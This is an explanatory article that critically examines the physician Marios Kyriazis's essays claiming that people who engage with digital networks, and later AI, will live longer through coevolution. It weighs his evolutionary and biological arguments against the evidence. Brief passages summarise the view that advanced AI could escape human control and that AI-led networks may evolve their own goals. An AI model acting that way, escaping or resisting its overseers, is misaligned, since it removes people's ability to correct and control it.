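# Marios Kyriazis on human coevolution and symbiosis with AI

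## Who Marios Kyriazis is and what his essays claim

Marios Kyriazis (born 1956) is a Cypriot physician and gerontologist, a specialist in ageing. Since about 2010 he has argued that people and digital technology are evolving into one system, and that those who take an active part in it will think better and live longer. His idea is part of a wider discussion of coevolution, in which humans and artificial intelligence (AI) shape each other over time. Writers on the subject also use the term symbiosis, a close and lasting association between two different kinds of thing. Kyriazis means a symbiosis that helps both partners, although in biology the term also covers associations that harm one of them.

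Kyriazis has made his case mostly in short essays for general readers, written for the Lifeboat Foundation's blog and for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank in the United States. The account below uses ten Lifeboat essays, dating from April 2013 to *Is physical pleasure bad for your health?* (2016), as well as one journal article and the abstract of one preprint. It does not use any essays from the IEET's own site.

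### From supplements to networks

Kyriazis studied medicine in Perugia and Rome, graduated in 1982 and worked as a junior doctor in Cyprus, New York and England, according to *Marios Kyriazis*, a profile by ideaXme, an organisation he advises. In 1990 he earned a master's degree in gerontology from King's College London and a diploma in geriatric medicine from the Royal College of Physicians. In 1992 he founded the British Longevity Society, a non-profit meant to give the public research-based information on healthy ageing. He wrote a medical column for *Yours* magazine for four years and several popular books. Some of the books promoted particular substances, such as a supplement in *Carnosine: And Other Elixirs of Youth* and an eye drop in *The Cataract Cure*.

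By 2013, Kyriazis no longer expected a substance to end ageing. In *The Life Extension Hubris*, published that year, he discusses carnosine again, this time as evidence that his field has made little progress in a century.

The change seems to date from around 2010, when he developed what he calls the ELPIs hypothesis, short for "Extreme Lifespans through Perpetual-equalising Interventions". He then set up the ELPIs Foundation for Indefinite Lifespans to study ageing, and introduced it to Lifeboat's readers in November 2013. The foundation focuses more on why ageing happens than on how. Kyriazis explains the difference with polio. A doctor can describe how the disease destroys motor neurons and try to repair them, but the obvious cure is to eradicate the virus. In ageing, he thinks, the equivalent of the virus is an evolutionary trade-off in which the body goes short of repair so that reproduction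 can succeed. The analogy is loose, because nobody knows how to eliminate a species' evolutionary history the way public health campaigns can eliminate a virus.

The Ronin Institute, an organisation for independent scholars, also lists him as an affiliate researcher of the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group at the University of Brussels. Much of his vocabulary comes from that group. Kyriazis quotes at length from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who has directed the Global Brain Institute since its founding in 2012. According to PESA Agora, an online magazine on the philosophy of education, the institute has close ties to the Brussels group.

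Kyriazis has written over 800 papers, books and articles, according to *Soulla Louca*, a Cypriot wiki page from Future Worlds Center that carries his biography under somebody else's name. That total includes both scientific and lay writing, so it is a poor measure of how much research he has published.

### Transhumanism, the global brain and the AI-risk view

The same wiki page places Kyriazis in the transhumanist movement. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* describes its core as support for the technological upgrading of the human species, but says its schisms make it hard to define. Max More, one of its leading proponents, includes the study of such technologies' dangers in transhumanism. Kyriazis shares the goal of abolishing ageing, but he disagrees with transhumanists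 who expect to achieve it by repairing the body. He has called SENS, the best-known programme of that kind, essentially useless against ageing. He made that criticism in *Rejuvenation Research*, where ideaXme lists him as a member of the editorial board, and the journal's editor published a rebuttal.

The IEET has a more political outlook. Its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) calls the institute's orientation "technoprogressive", meaning that it believes technological progress can be good for human development if technologies are safe and equitably distributed. Kyriazis says much less about safety or fair distribution. In *The Seven Fallacies of Aging* (2013), he responds to the worry that only a rich elite would escape ageing by saying that money is irrelevant and that intellectual effort is what counts. His answer leaves out people who want to take part but lack a computer, free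 time or an internet connection.

The global brain is the network of people and communication technologies, regarded as one system that processes information. In *Systems neuroscience in focus*, an opinion article in a neuroscience journal, Kyriazis (2015) describes it as a self-organising system that includes everyone who uses communication technologies and any new properties that emerge from their connections. Its basic unit is what he calls the noeme, a person's mind together with their digital presence. Heylighen (2017), in *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, likens the network to a nervous system for the whole of society. Kyriazis points out that the brain and the internet do share some structure, since both are "small worlds", in which information can get from any unit to any other in a few steps. But power grids have that property too, so it doesn't by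 itself show that the internet does anything like thinking.

The AI-risk view holds that advanced AI may escape human control or displace people, with severe or irreversible harm. It draws on the work of the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in many versions the danger comes from a system that is far more capable than people and indifferent to them. Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* makes an evolutionary case for this worry: AIs could adapt faster than fruit flies, selection would make them hard to control, and evolution tends to favour selfish behaviour. Kyriazis also starts from evolution, but he expects it to keep people alive for longer. The two outlooks have been closely linked from the start, since Bostrom co-founded the IEET in 2004 with the bioethicist James Hughes.

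### The main claims

Kyriazis returns to the same few claims throughout the essays and the 2015 article:

- Humans and technology form one evolving system.
- A person who joins that system actively will benefit, in mind and in body.
- Ageing will end through this process and not through a drug.

For the first claim, Kyriazis relies on experiments in which researchers passed signals directly from one brain to another, in rats and then in people. He writes that the line between brain function and digital technology is becoming indistinct, and that modern humans are turning into an amalgam of the two, though he calls the present "brain nets" rudimentary. Most of his other examples are ordinary services such as Google, Wikipedia and Twitter, which he says have begun to give people "god-like" omniscience and omnipresence. The article offers very little evidence that people who use these services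 are merging with them.

The second claim comes with practical advice. Kyriazis recommends hyperconnection, his word for dense, purposeful participation in digital networks, and wants people to exchange actionable information, meaning information that requires a response from the recipient. In *Online anonymity, privacy, and longevity* (2014), he tells readers to build a strong social media base, stay visible, use a single username everywhere, avoid trivial use of the internet and not worry too much about privacy, which he considers "grossly overrated". The journal article, published a few months later, repeats most of this advice but leaves out the line about privacy. In it, Kyriazis also concedes that the benefits of such habits are not well studied, and the two works he cites as promising are about video games, not the habits on his list.

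It is also unclear whether readers who follow Kyriazis's advice should expect to live longer themselves or only to help others live longer. In *Alchemy vs Networks* (2014), he promises individual readers a better chance of defying ageing if they make themselves useful to a wider network. Elsewhere he says the process needs hundreds of millions of participants, and according to his Ronin Institute profile, it does not depend on individual endeavour. Both could be true if a small personal benefit came first and a large collective one later, but he never makes this distinction.

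Kyriazis is most emphatic about the third claim. In *Alchemy vs Networks*, he writes that a physical cure for ageing does not exist and never will, though he accepts that biotechnology is useful against particular diseases. He had earlier argued from history, in *The Life Extension Hubris*, that electronics improves exponentially while medicine stands still, with doctors still treating the common cold with rest and fluids, as Hippocrates did. His examples are selective, and the argument is hard to reconcile with the later essay, where he credits technology with protecting people from infections, because much of that protection came from medicine in the form of vaccines and antibiotics.

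His more careful argument is about delivery. In *A fanciful approach to curing ageing* (2014), Kyriazis supposes that rejuvenation would require bone marrow transplants, of which doctors then performed about 60,000 a year worldwide. Treating 1% of humanity each year would take 70 million. He calculates that if capacity grew by 20% a year, it would reach about a million patients after ten years, and he concludes that medicine could only ever treat 0.015% of people. That conclusion doesn't follow, because growth of 20% a year multiplies capacity by about six in one decade and by more than a thousand in four. On his own assumption, the world would reach 70 million transplants a year after about 39 years, which is within the 20 to 50 years over which he thinks the delivery methods might stay the same. Such growth is unlikely to last four decades, and the burden on patients that he describes (injections,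 possible chemotherapy, up to three months in a germ-free room) is real. He has shown that one demanding procedure scales badly, but a cheap pill, if anyone found one, would not face the same obstacle.

### The essays and the place of AI in them

Lifeboat's author page lists fifteen posts by Kyriazis. The first five are *Stoic Philosophy and Human Immortality* (November 19, 2010), *Human Biological Immortality in 50 years* (February 1, 2011), *The Global Brain and its role in Human Immortality* (February 17, 2011), *Life expectancy and Fibonacci* (November 8, 2011) and *The importance of using the correct terms* (November 13, 2012). Only the first three titles use the word "immortality". By late 2013 he was telling readers that he sought an indefinite lifespan, not an infinite one, because accidents and violence would still kill people who did not age. The table covers the other ten posts.

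| Date | Essay | Thesis | Technology it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2013 | *The Life Extension Hubris* | Biotechnology moves too slowly to end ageing on its own | Electronics, as a contrast to medicine |
| June 22, 2013 | *Extreme Lifespans via Exposure to Information* | A constant load of actionable information could redirect the body's resources to its own repair | Digital networks, among other kinds of stimulation |
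| November 21, 2013 | *Defying Aging* | Research should go after the evolutionary reasons for ageing | The global brain |
| November 28, 2013 | *Sexuality, Evolution and the Abolition of Aging* | As technology secures survival, reproduction matters less and ageing recedes | Three kinds, with AI in brackets |
| December 19, 2013 | *The Seven Fallacies of Aging* | Mass engagement with technology will end ageing; pills and money will not | Digital networks |
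| July 12, 2014 | *Online anonymity, privacy, and longevity* | Well-connected, well-known people are likelier to live longer | Social media and the global brain |
| October 17, 2014 | *Alchemy vs Networks* | Evolution will preserve people who are useful to a technological society | A "techno-cultural" network |
| November 26, 2014 | *A fanciful approach to curing ageing* | Medicine could not deliver rejuvenation therapies to whole populations | Medical biotechnology |
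| July 14, 2015 | *The 'Indispensable Soma' theory of ageing* | Repair resources can shift from reproductive cells back to the body | Mentioned only in passing |
| July 14, 2016 | *Is physical pleasure bad for your health?* | People who pursue a higher purpose probably outlive those who pursue pleasure | Hyperconnection, as one form of purpose |

None of the fifteen titles mentions AI, and the term appears only once in the ten essays of the table, without further discussion. It is in the fourth step of the argument in *Sexuality, Evolution and the Abolition of Aging*, after a list, taken from Heylighen, of traits that evolution supposedly produces in order, from mobility and sensation up to culture and technology. Kyriazis then names three kinds of technology that could let people survive without relying on reproduction: biomedical technology, "general mechanical technology (includes AI)",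 and digital communications technology. He considers the last the most promising for radical life extension.

When Kyriazis wrote in 2013 about people evolving together with technology, he meant a network of humans who send one another information through machines. He classed AI with mechanical devices, which was reasonable then but is hard to defend now that people reach AI systems through the same networks and often talk to them as they would to another person. Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026) updates the global brain idea to reflect this change. In her version, increasingly powerful AI systems form the connections, many humans become nodes, and the resulting networks may evolve goals of their own, which raises the question of how anyone would control them.

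Kyriazis's own writing has moved more slowly in that direction. In the 2015 article he includes "artificial agents" in the noeme and describes a developing cognitive relationship between them and humans. He also suggests using laws that apply to any artificial intelligence medium to improve human health, but doesn't say which laws. AI becomes prominent only in *Cognitive Hormesis and Somatic Maintenance*, a preprint that Kyriazis, Gonos and Fontana submitted to the journal *JMIR Aging* on July 29, 2026. They write that the digital networks around people are "increasingly encompassing" AI systems, and that people who engage meaningfully with "complex, AI-mediated environments" may benefit.

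The tone has also become more cautious. In 2014 Kyriazis called the end of ageing "quite possible, even inevitable". In 2026 he and his colleagues write that engaged people may experience indirect biological benefits, and their practical aim is to reduce the impact of ageing. Their abstract still describes AI as part of the surroundings in which people think and act. It does not explain how AI might change in response to them, which coevolution would also require.

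## The evolutionary argument that connected people will live longer

Kyriazis never sets out the whole argument in one place. *Alchemy vs Networks* has the conclusion, the essays of 2013 have the evolutionary background, and two papers, *Reversal of informational entropy and the acquisition of germ-like immortality* (2013) and *Technological integration and hyper-connectivity* (2014), supply the reasoning about information and networks. Put together, it goes like this:

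1. Evolution tends to produce greater complexity, and more complex things survive better.
2. Complex systems hold on to the parts that are useful to them.
3. People who use digital networks are becoming parts of such a system, the global brain.
4. Human bodies age because evolution has directed the resources for repair to reproductive cells.
5. In a safe, technological society, it costs less to keep an experienced person alive than to raise and train a replacement.
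6. Resources will therefore shift from reproduction to bodily repair, and useful, well-connected people will live longer.

Premise 4 is close to a standard theory in biology. The others are more speculative, and Kyriazis owes several of them to Heylighen.

### Complexity and survival

The idea that evolution has a direction comes from Heylighen, who thinks his list of traits would hold for life anywhere in the universe. In the 2013 paper, Kyriazis builds on this idea to argue that organised information creates complexity, that complexity makes an organism work better, and that an organism that works better survives longer. Ageing reverses this process, because old bodies lose complexity (the heartbeat, for example, varies in simpler ways). He concludes that taking in more meaningful information could restore the complexity lost with age.

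Evolution often makes organisms simpler. Tapeworms have lost the gut their ancestors had, and many cave fish have lost their eyes. The best evidence for Kyriazis's view is that the maximum complexity of organisms has increased over the history of life, but that doesn't put any particular species under pressure to become more complex. Complexity doesn't protect against ageing either, since hydras, which are very simple freshwater animals, show no signs of ageing, while people do. The argument also uses the word "information" in different senses. The information an old heart has lost is a pattern in its own activity, and reading a useful article doesn't restore it.

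Heylighen's own account of ageing is more careful. In *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), he uses the law of requisite variety, a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, in this form:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B

H(E) is the range over which the body's vital variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, can stray. That range can be smaller if a person meets fewer kinds of threat, H(D), has more ways to respond, H(A), is less uncertain about which response fits which threat, H(A|D), or has larger physical reserves, B. Kyriazis cites the same law to argue that people in a more complex environment must take in more information. In Heylighen's version, information helps only if it improves a person's responses, and avoiding danger, sleeping well or building muscle can also reduce H(E). The two have influenced each other, and Heylighen cites Kyriazis on hormesis,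 a beneficial response to a mild stress that would be harmful in a larger dose.

### The disposable soma theory and its reversal

The soma is the body apart from its reproductive cells, or germ cells. According to the biologist Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, bodies age because evolution favours spending limited resources on reproduction rather than on repairing the body indefinitely. As Heylighen explains, once the genes are safely passed to the offspring, keeping the parent alive brings little or no benefit. Most wild animals die of hunger, cold or predators before they grow old, so genes for better repair in old age are rarely useful.

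Kyriazis applies this trade-off to DNA repair and proposes, in his indispensable soma hypothesis, that it can be reversed. He cites laboratory findings, several of them in worms, that damage to germ cells can trigger better repair elsewhere in the body. He infers that mental engagement with a technological society could also shift resources toward repairing the rest of the body.

As a result, Kyriazis expects people's damaged genetic material to become unsuitable for reproduction, and he counts this as a benefit because it would prevent overpopulation. If he is right, readers who follow his advice about social media could harm their fertility, but his lists of tips don't mention this. It is also unclear how much the body would gain. Reproduction uses a lot of resources mainly because of mating, pregnancy and raising the young. Germ cells are a tiny part of the body, so the resources that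 go into repairing their DNA probably wouldn't support much repair elsewhere.

Kyriazis expects the shift to happen because a society that has spent decades educating someone loses that investment when they die. But natural selection acts through the genes that people pass on, and no biological mechanism turns a saving for society into longer lives for its members. His best support is a theory by Yun and colleagues, which he quotes in the 2013 paper. They suggest that organisms evolve by competing for energy, and that living indefinitely may come to use energy more efficiently than a cycle of births and deaths. But an organism that put the energy it saved into offspring would leave more descendants than one that used it on itself.

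### How far the noeme is a merger

In his 2015 article, Kyriazis defines the noeme more exactly, as a combination of a physical brain function and an "outsourced" virtual one, and he counts the person's social interactions as part of it. The 2014 paper gives it a formula:

N(t) = P·Wⁿ·S + L(t)·U

P is the person, W is the number of webpages they are connected to, and L(t) is their links over time. S, the strength of their presence, is the sum of how consistent their username is, how expressive their pages are and how credible they are online. U, the unity of their connections, is the product of frequency, meaningfulness and repeatability. The formula is really a list of things Kyriazis considers important, written as algebra, since he doesn't explain how to turn a person into a number or what n stands for, and no term represents the length of a life.

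Calling this a merger of human and machine overstates it, because somebody with a busy online life has the same kind of body as somebody with none. Direct links between brains would come closer, but Kyriazis expects noemes to connect in that way only "perhaps soon". He could reply that a tool can be part of how someone thinks without being attached to them, as a notebook is for a person with a poor memory. That is a reasonable view of thinking, but sharing a task with a machine doesn't mean sharing a lifespan with it. People can delete all their accounts and carry on living, and Aristotle, whom Kyriazis cites on the good life, has a large digital presence more than 2,300 years after his death. Kyriazis nevertheless writes in the 2014 paper that a badly integrated noeme can lead to the early ageing and death of its "human host", though he gives no evidence for this.

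### Natural selection over generations

Kyriazis conflates two ways technology might lengthen lives. One is natural selection, which makes genes for a longer life more common over many generations. The other is a bodily response, in which a living person's cells repair themselves better because of what that person does. Selection can't lengthen the life of anyone alive now, because it only changes which genes later generations inherit. A bodily response might, but it wouldn't require humans to evolve further. In *Extreme Lifespans via Exposure to Information*, Kyriazis moves from one to the other when he describes the energy a brain needs to absorb information and then says that nature will have to choose between the cycle of birth and death and the survival of the individual.

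A hypothetical example shows why selection is unlikely to do what he wants. Suppose half of a population carries a heritable variant that lengthens life but cuts the average number of children from 2.0 to 1.6. Carriers then have a relative fitness of 1.6 ÷ 2.0, or 0.8. In a simple model in which everyone has one copy of the gene and passes it to all their children, the share of carriers, p, changes in each generation to:

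p′ = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 1 − p)

Carriers' share of newborns drops from 50% to 44% after one generation, to 25% after five and to about 10% after ten. Carriers would be somewhat more common among the living because they live longer, but their share would still shrink towards zero.

The result would change if carriers had just as many children over a longer period, or if they used their extra years to help relatives survive. Under ordinary two-parent inheritance, a grandchild is half as likely as a child to inherit a particular variant. To make up for having 0.4 fewer children, each carrier would have to save about 0.8 grandchildren who would otherwise have died young. Kyriazis comes close to the argument about relatives when he cites Kirkwood's account of menopause as an adaptation that gave older women a biological advantage. This is probably his strongest evolutionary point, but the advantage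 comes from helping family. Sharing valuable information with strangers helps carriers and non-carriers equally, so it doesn't spread the variant.

Even if natural selection favored the longer lives Kyriazis predicts, it would be slow. A variant that started in 1% of people and gave them 25% more children than everyone else would take about 21 generations to reach half the population. At 25 years per generation, that is more than 500 years.

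Kyriazis avoids some of these problems by redefining fitness. In the 2013 paper he defines it mainly as resilience during change and plays down reproduction, and in 2014 he acknowledges that this is not the traditional Darwinian definition. A childless person who lived to 150 would be very fit by his definition. But natural selection would still favour the genes of people who had more surviving children, so he can't rely on it to spread the kind of fitness he describes.

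### A response within one lifetime

The bodily mechanism in the 2013 paper is easier to take seriously. Kyriazis uses vision as his example. Light reaches the retina, cells there send signals to the brain, and every step uses energy. He cites an estimate that signalling takes 50–80% of the energy consumed, leaving the rest for maintenance and repair. He argues that if useful information keeps arriving, the demand for energy eventually pushes the body over a threshold, after which the body diverts resources from the germ cells. Some of those resources go into repair, because a damaged neuron can't process information well.

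Kyriazis doesn't explain why the germ cells should be the ones to lose resources. A person who needed more energy could eat more or burn fat. Heavier signalling could also leave neurons with less energy for their own repair. Kyriazis takes the idea of a sudden threshold from work by Kiss and colleagues, who say that such a transition requires a reduction in available resources as well as new challenges, but the users of digital technology he has in mind are mostly well fed. His paper also includes an equation for how active the brain is, in which too much stimulation is unhealthy. He doesn't say how to tell how much is too much, so by his own account the "relentless" exposure he describes could be harmful.

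Kyriazis replies with a fair comparison to physical exercise. Raichlen and Polk proposed that sustained running and walking raised the levels of growth factors in hunter-gatherers' blood, and that these growth factors reached the brain and helped neurons grow. If physical exertion can benefit the brain, mental exertion might benefit the rest of the body, a possibility researchers can test.

Heylighen suggests a better version of the mechanism, which doesn't need any transfer from germ cells. He argues that the body normally keeps some resources in reserve for emergencies, which is why runners go fastest near the finish, when they should be most tired. A short, intense and unfamiliar challenge may cause the body to release more resources than it needs, and the surplus can repair older damage too. His plan depends on brief challenges with plenty of food and rest in between, whereas Kyriazis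 recommends "constant stimulation".

### From useful nodes to repaired bodies

The 2014 paper introduces what Kyriazis calls the Law of Requisite Usefulness, under which a system retains each part for a time proportional to the part's contribution to the system's ability to adapt. He draws on research showing that well-connected avatars last longer in virtual worlds and that neurons are more likely to survive when they are active. He reasons that people are parts of the global brain, so they too should live longer when they are well connected and active.

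An avatar "survives" when its owner keeps logging in, which doesn't involve anyone's cells. Neurons survive biologically, through chemical processes inside a single body. Those processes could evolve because the cells of a body share nearly all their genes and depend on the same organism to reproduce. People on a network aren't related in that way, and biologists know of no signal through which a person's usefulness to society could reach their cells. A network can also preserve a function while replacing the part, as a company does when an employee retires. If AI systems became more useful than people, the same rule would favour the machines.

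Kyriazis also cites an experiment in which neurons transplanted into a younger animal survived as long as their new host. He suggests that noemes might likewise last as long as the global brain. But the neurons got oxygen and nutrients from the host's blood, and the internet doesn't supply these to a person's cells.

Kyriazis admits that it is "yet unclear" how usefulness would lead to physical longevity. As support in principle, he cites a 2014 paper in *Nature* by Obokata and colleagues, who reported that an external stimulus could turn adult cells back into stem cells. *Nature* retracted that paper in July 2014, after an investigation found misconduct.

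The most sensible defence of his rule is that societies look after people they value, with money, medical care and company. This could well lengthen their lives, but by ordinary means, such as earlier treatment for a heart condition, and they would still age. The same would be true of a valued village doctor who never went online.

### Falling birth rates as evidence

In *Sexuality, Evolution and the Abolition of Aging*, Kyriazis says that any sign of reproduction becoming less important would mean his argument is likely correct. He sees such signs in the spread of sexual practices that don't produce children, among which he includes homosexuality. He also speculates that lower sperm counts and more frequent undescended testicles may be part of a "procreative shutdown".

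There are simpler explanations. *The fountain of health*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that fertility seems to decline as economies develop. Development brings contraception, education and lower child mortality as well as internet access, so we would expect connected societies to have smaller families anyway. Birth rates in much of Europe were already falling in the late nineteenth century, well before digital networks. Same-sex relationships go back much further than that, and we can learn little about human biology from their greater visibility today.

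Kyriazis could answer that technology in his sense includes vaccines and clean water, and that parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. This plausibly explains why births fall, but it doesn't show that the resources saved go into the parents' bodies. A couple who use contraception avoid the physical strain of pregnancy, but their bodies still maintain eggs and sperm. Better evidence for his theory would be a finding that, among equally wealthy people, the more connected ones have both lower fertility and better bodily repair.

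Low birth rates do help him answer the objection that a world without ageing would become overcrowded. The same post points out that a population in which each generation is smaller than the last would level off even if nobody died. If couples kept having 1.6 children on average, each generation would be 0.8 times the size of the one before, and the total population would level off at five times the size of the first generation.

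### The exchange with Aubrey de Grey

The evolutionary argument owes some of its appeal to Kyriazis's claim that medicine can't achieve this increase in lifespan. According to *Alchemy vs Networks*, the reasons he gave in *Rejuvenation Research* in 2014 include pleiotropy (one gene affects several traits, so changing it has side effects), interactions between many drugs taken together, drug tolerance, patients who don't keep to their treatment, and the unpredictable behaviour of networks of cells.

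The editor who replied to him was the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who devised SENS, a programme that would periodically repair the damage of ageing with treatments such as stem cells and immune therapies. De Grey's response appeared in the same issue. Kyriazis dismissed it as "weak and mostly irrelevant" and said it strengthened his own point, but he didn't discuss de Grey's arguments.

De Grey defended SENS against earlier critics in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006). He writes that its treatments may be feasible, comprehensive and open to gradual refinement enough to prevent death from old age within decades. He expects the first therapies to be imperfect and to add perhaps 30 years of healthy life, which would give researchers time to improve them. Kyriazis's strongest practical evidence, the burden of today's bone marrow transplants, doesn't refute a plan that depends on replacing early methods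 with better ones.

In *Translating laboratory anti-aging biotechnology into applied clinical practice*, Kyriazis (2015) responded to the criticism that he was too pessimistic. He accepted that new methods might make each treatment milder and more effective, but argued that people would need so many treatments that small problems would add up. This argument has some merit. If someone needed 20 treatments, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious side effect, the chance of at least one would be about 33%. But whether that risk is acceptable depends on the alternative, and untreated ageing is also dangerous. Kyriazis concluded that such therapies are "medically undeliverable", a much stronger claim than his argument supports.

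His point about unpredictable networks of cells also applies to his proposal. If nobody can foresee how the body will react to outside interference, its reaction to a lifetime of deliberate stimulation may be just as unpredictable.

Clinical results so far offer de Grey little support. *Bridging expectations and science*, a roadmap for the field, finds that gene and stem cell therapies for longevity still lack robust human trials, and it lists large-scale manufacturing among the unsolved problems. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a review of drugs meant to slow ageing, says their translation into effective human treatments has been limited, partly because short-lived laboratory animals differ from people and partly because there is no validated clinical measure of ageing. Kyriazis was right to warn of a gap between the laboratory and the clinic, but further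 research might remove these obstacles, although he says it never will.

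## Laboratory and human evidence on mental stimulation and ageing

Kyriazis can be right about people alive today only if mental effort triggers repair throughout the body and that repair slows ageing. His evidence comes mostly from worms and from a comparison with exercise and fasting. Studies of people are larger and more recent, but nearly all measure how well people think rather than how long they live.

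### Hormesis

Exercise is a familiar example of hormesis, the benefit that can come from a mild stress. A hard run strains the muscles, which recover and grow stronger, but too much running injures them. On a graph of benefit against dose, the line rises and then falls. The response can also leave a living system better able to withstand a more severe challenge, according to Calabrese and Mattson (2017), in *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?*

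In *The Impact of Hormesis, Neuronal Stress Response, and Reproduction, upon Clinical Aging*, Kyriazis, Swas and Orlova (2023) argue that fasting, heat, cold and exercise slightly disturb cells, which respond by switching on repair that can also clear up older damage. One such repair process is autophagy, in which cells break down and recycle their own worn parts. Exercise and short fasts both increase autophagy, and the authors infer that "cognitive stress" may do the same.

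The inference is weak because fasting deprives cells of nutrients and heat directly damages their proteins, while a difficult email does neither. Mental stress does reach the rest of the body through hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol, so some effect is possible. But fear and overwork also raise those hormones, and prolonged stress of that kind is bad for health.

Another problem is the lack of a way to measure the dose. Kyriazis and colleagues offer what they call a crude test: if information seems novel, hormesis is probably taking place, and if it seems boring, it probably isn't. But a feeling of novelty doesn't show whether cells have repaired themselves. A supporter could also attribute any benefit to the right amount of information and any harm to too much. A proper test would give people different amounts of demanding information and measure autophagy or DNA repair, which should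 rise and then fall as the amount increases.

The closest animal evidence comes from environmental enrichment, which gives laboratory animals more varied and stimulating surroundings. In the 2013 paper, Kyriazis cites Arranz and colleagues (2010), who reported that long-term enrichment improved the immune systems of ageing mice and lengthened their lives. Mice are much closer to humans than worms are, and lifespan is the outcome he cares about. But enrichment usually adds exercise and company as well as novelty, and because ordinary laboratory cages are so bare, the comparison may mostly show the harm of deprivation. Kyriazis wrote that the effect of enrichment on healthy lifespan was unclear, and that it was certainly unclear whether it could take people past the current maximum of about 122 years.

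### The worm experiments

In *The 'Indispensable Soma' theory of ageing*, Kyriazis bases his reversal of the disposable soma theory on experiments with the roundworm *C. elegans*.

Hsin and Kenyon (1999), in *Signals from the reproductive system regulate the lifespan of C. elegans*, used a laser to kill the cells that would have produced the worms' germ line, and the worms lived about 60% longer. When they also destroyed the cells that form the rest of the reproductive organ, the worms were just as sterile but had a normal lifespan. Both groups should have lived longer if the extra life came simply from resources saved on reproduction. The result suggests that the reproductive system sends signals that affect ageing, which doesn't fit the simple transfer of resources that Kyriazis describes.

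Ermolaeva and colleagues (2013), in *DNA damage in germ cells induces an innate immune response that triggers systemic stress resistance*, found that worms with damaged DNA in their germ cells were better at surviving heat and oxidative stress. They traced the effect to a protein in the germ cells that set off an immune response, which made the body better at clearing damaged proteins. Kyriazis takes this to mean that when the species can't survive, nature at least preserves the individual. Ermolaeva and colleagues instead proposed that the body endures so that the worm can reproduce later.

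The third finding concerns IRE-1, a sensor that responds when misfolded proteins build up inside a cell. Levi-Ferber and colleagues (2014), in *It's All in Your Mind*, found that the stress from this buildup made more of the worms' germ cells self-destruct. Activating IRE-1 in a single type of sensory neuron was enough to cause this effect. Kyriazis expects a similar effect from "neuronal positive stress", by which he means exposure to meaningful information.

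The germ cells that self-destruct in adult worms are already maturing into eggs, whereas the longer lifespan depends on losing the stem cells that produce them. Worms that merely fail to make eggs or sperm don't generally live longer. These results therefore don't show that stressed neurons lengthen life by killing germ cells. That explanation would be even harder to apply to women, since most biologists think women are born with all their eggs and so have no dividing germ stem cells to lose.

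These experiments show that neurons, germ cells and the rest of the body affect one another in worms. The researchers used lasers, damaged DNA and misfolded proteins, not information the worms could learn. Testing whether reading, conversation or digital engagement has any such effect in humans would require measuring germ cells and bodily repair before and after a period of mental stimulation.

### The 2023 review and the 2026 preprint

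The 2023 paper is a narrative review that builds its argument from a literature search, without a new experiment. Its preprint, *The Impact of Hormesis, Neuronal Stress Response, and Reproduction, Upon Clinical Ageing* (Kyriazis, Sawas and Orlova, 2023), lists more links between neurons and germ cells. For example, fruit flies without germ cells live longer, which extends the worm finding to a second species, and researchers have turned germ stem cells into neuron-like cells in the laboratory.

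Other items on the list have little bearing on ageing. Spermidine, a compound first found in semen, occurs in almost all living cells, but the authors ask why it should benefit neurons and treat it as a mediator between the two kinds of cell. They also note that progesterone acts on sperm through a receptor resembling one in the brain. Different tissues often use similar molecules, which doesn't mean that the tissues compete for the same repair resources.

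From this evidence, Kyriazis and colleagues conclude that people are already experiencing a shift of priorities from the germ line to the neuron, "for the first time in human history", but they cite no measurement of repair in human neurons and germ cells that shows this. They advise the public to seek out new digital information that requires constructive and creative action.

The published version is more careful in places. It adds that several researchers consider hormesis controversial, and it calls the foundations of hormesis "increasingly established" instead of "established". It also says that the molecular details are "still not very clear".

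In the 2026 preprint, Kyriazis and colleagues combine the indispensable soma hypothesis with the Law of Requisite Usefulness. Their abstract presents a hypothesis and a framework but no new data. It also weakens the law. In the 2014 version, a useful part of a system was supposed to last longer, whereas now it tends to become "more integrated and functionally significant", which is easier to believe but implies nothing about lifespan. The case for longer life therefore depends on the biological half of the argument, which is still based on enrichment, hormesis and communication between body and germ line.

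### Older people who use technology

Studies of older people find that those who use digital technology have better cognitive health. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies with 411,430 participants, whose average age was about 69 at the start. The odds of cognitive impairment among technology users were 0.42 times those among non-users (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 9.5% of users would be. In analyses of change over time, users had a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline.

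These results count against "digital dementia", the idea that a lifetime of using technology damages the mind. They are also consistent with Kyriazis's prediction that engaged people will think better. But the studies were observational, so the researchers compared people who had chosen to use technology with people who had not.

One difficulty is reverse causation. Someone whose memory is failing may find a new phone confusing and give up on it, so that poor cognition causes low technology use. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an American cohort study, memory declined faster in people who stopped shopping online. Stopping may have deprived them of useful stimulation, or they may have stopped because shopping had become too hard.

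A third factor, such as education, can also confound the association between technology use and cognition by affecting both. Suppose that internet use has no effect on cognition, and that half of a group of 1,000 people are highly educated. Of these, 80% use the internet and 10% are cognitively impaired, while in the other half 40% use it and 30% are impaired. There would be 100 impaired people among the 600 users and 100 among the 400 non-users. The resulting odds ratio of 0.6 could be mistaken for evidence that internet use strongly protects against impairment.

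Benge and Scullin found that the association between technology use and cognitive health remained when they accounted for health, socioeconomic status and signs of cognitive reserve (the brain's ability to cope with damage). However, many of the original studies had not adjusted for all these factors. In a short policy brief, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), Benge and Scullin report that only 15 studies controlled for socioeconomic status, 22 for health and 12 for social support. The brief says that technology "likely supports" cognitive health, which goes further than the paper's call for research into which way the causation runs. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre España adds that many studies relied on people's own reports of their technology use and didn't record when they had started using it.

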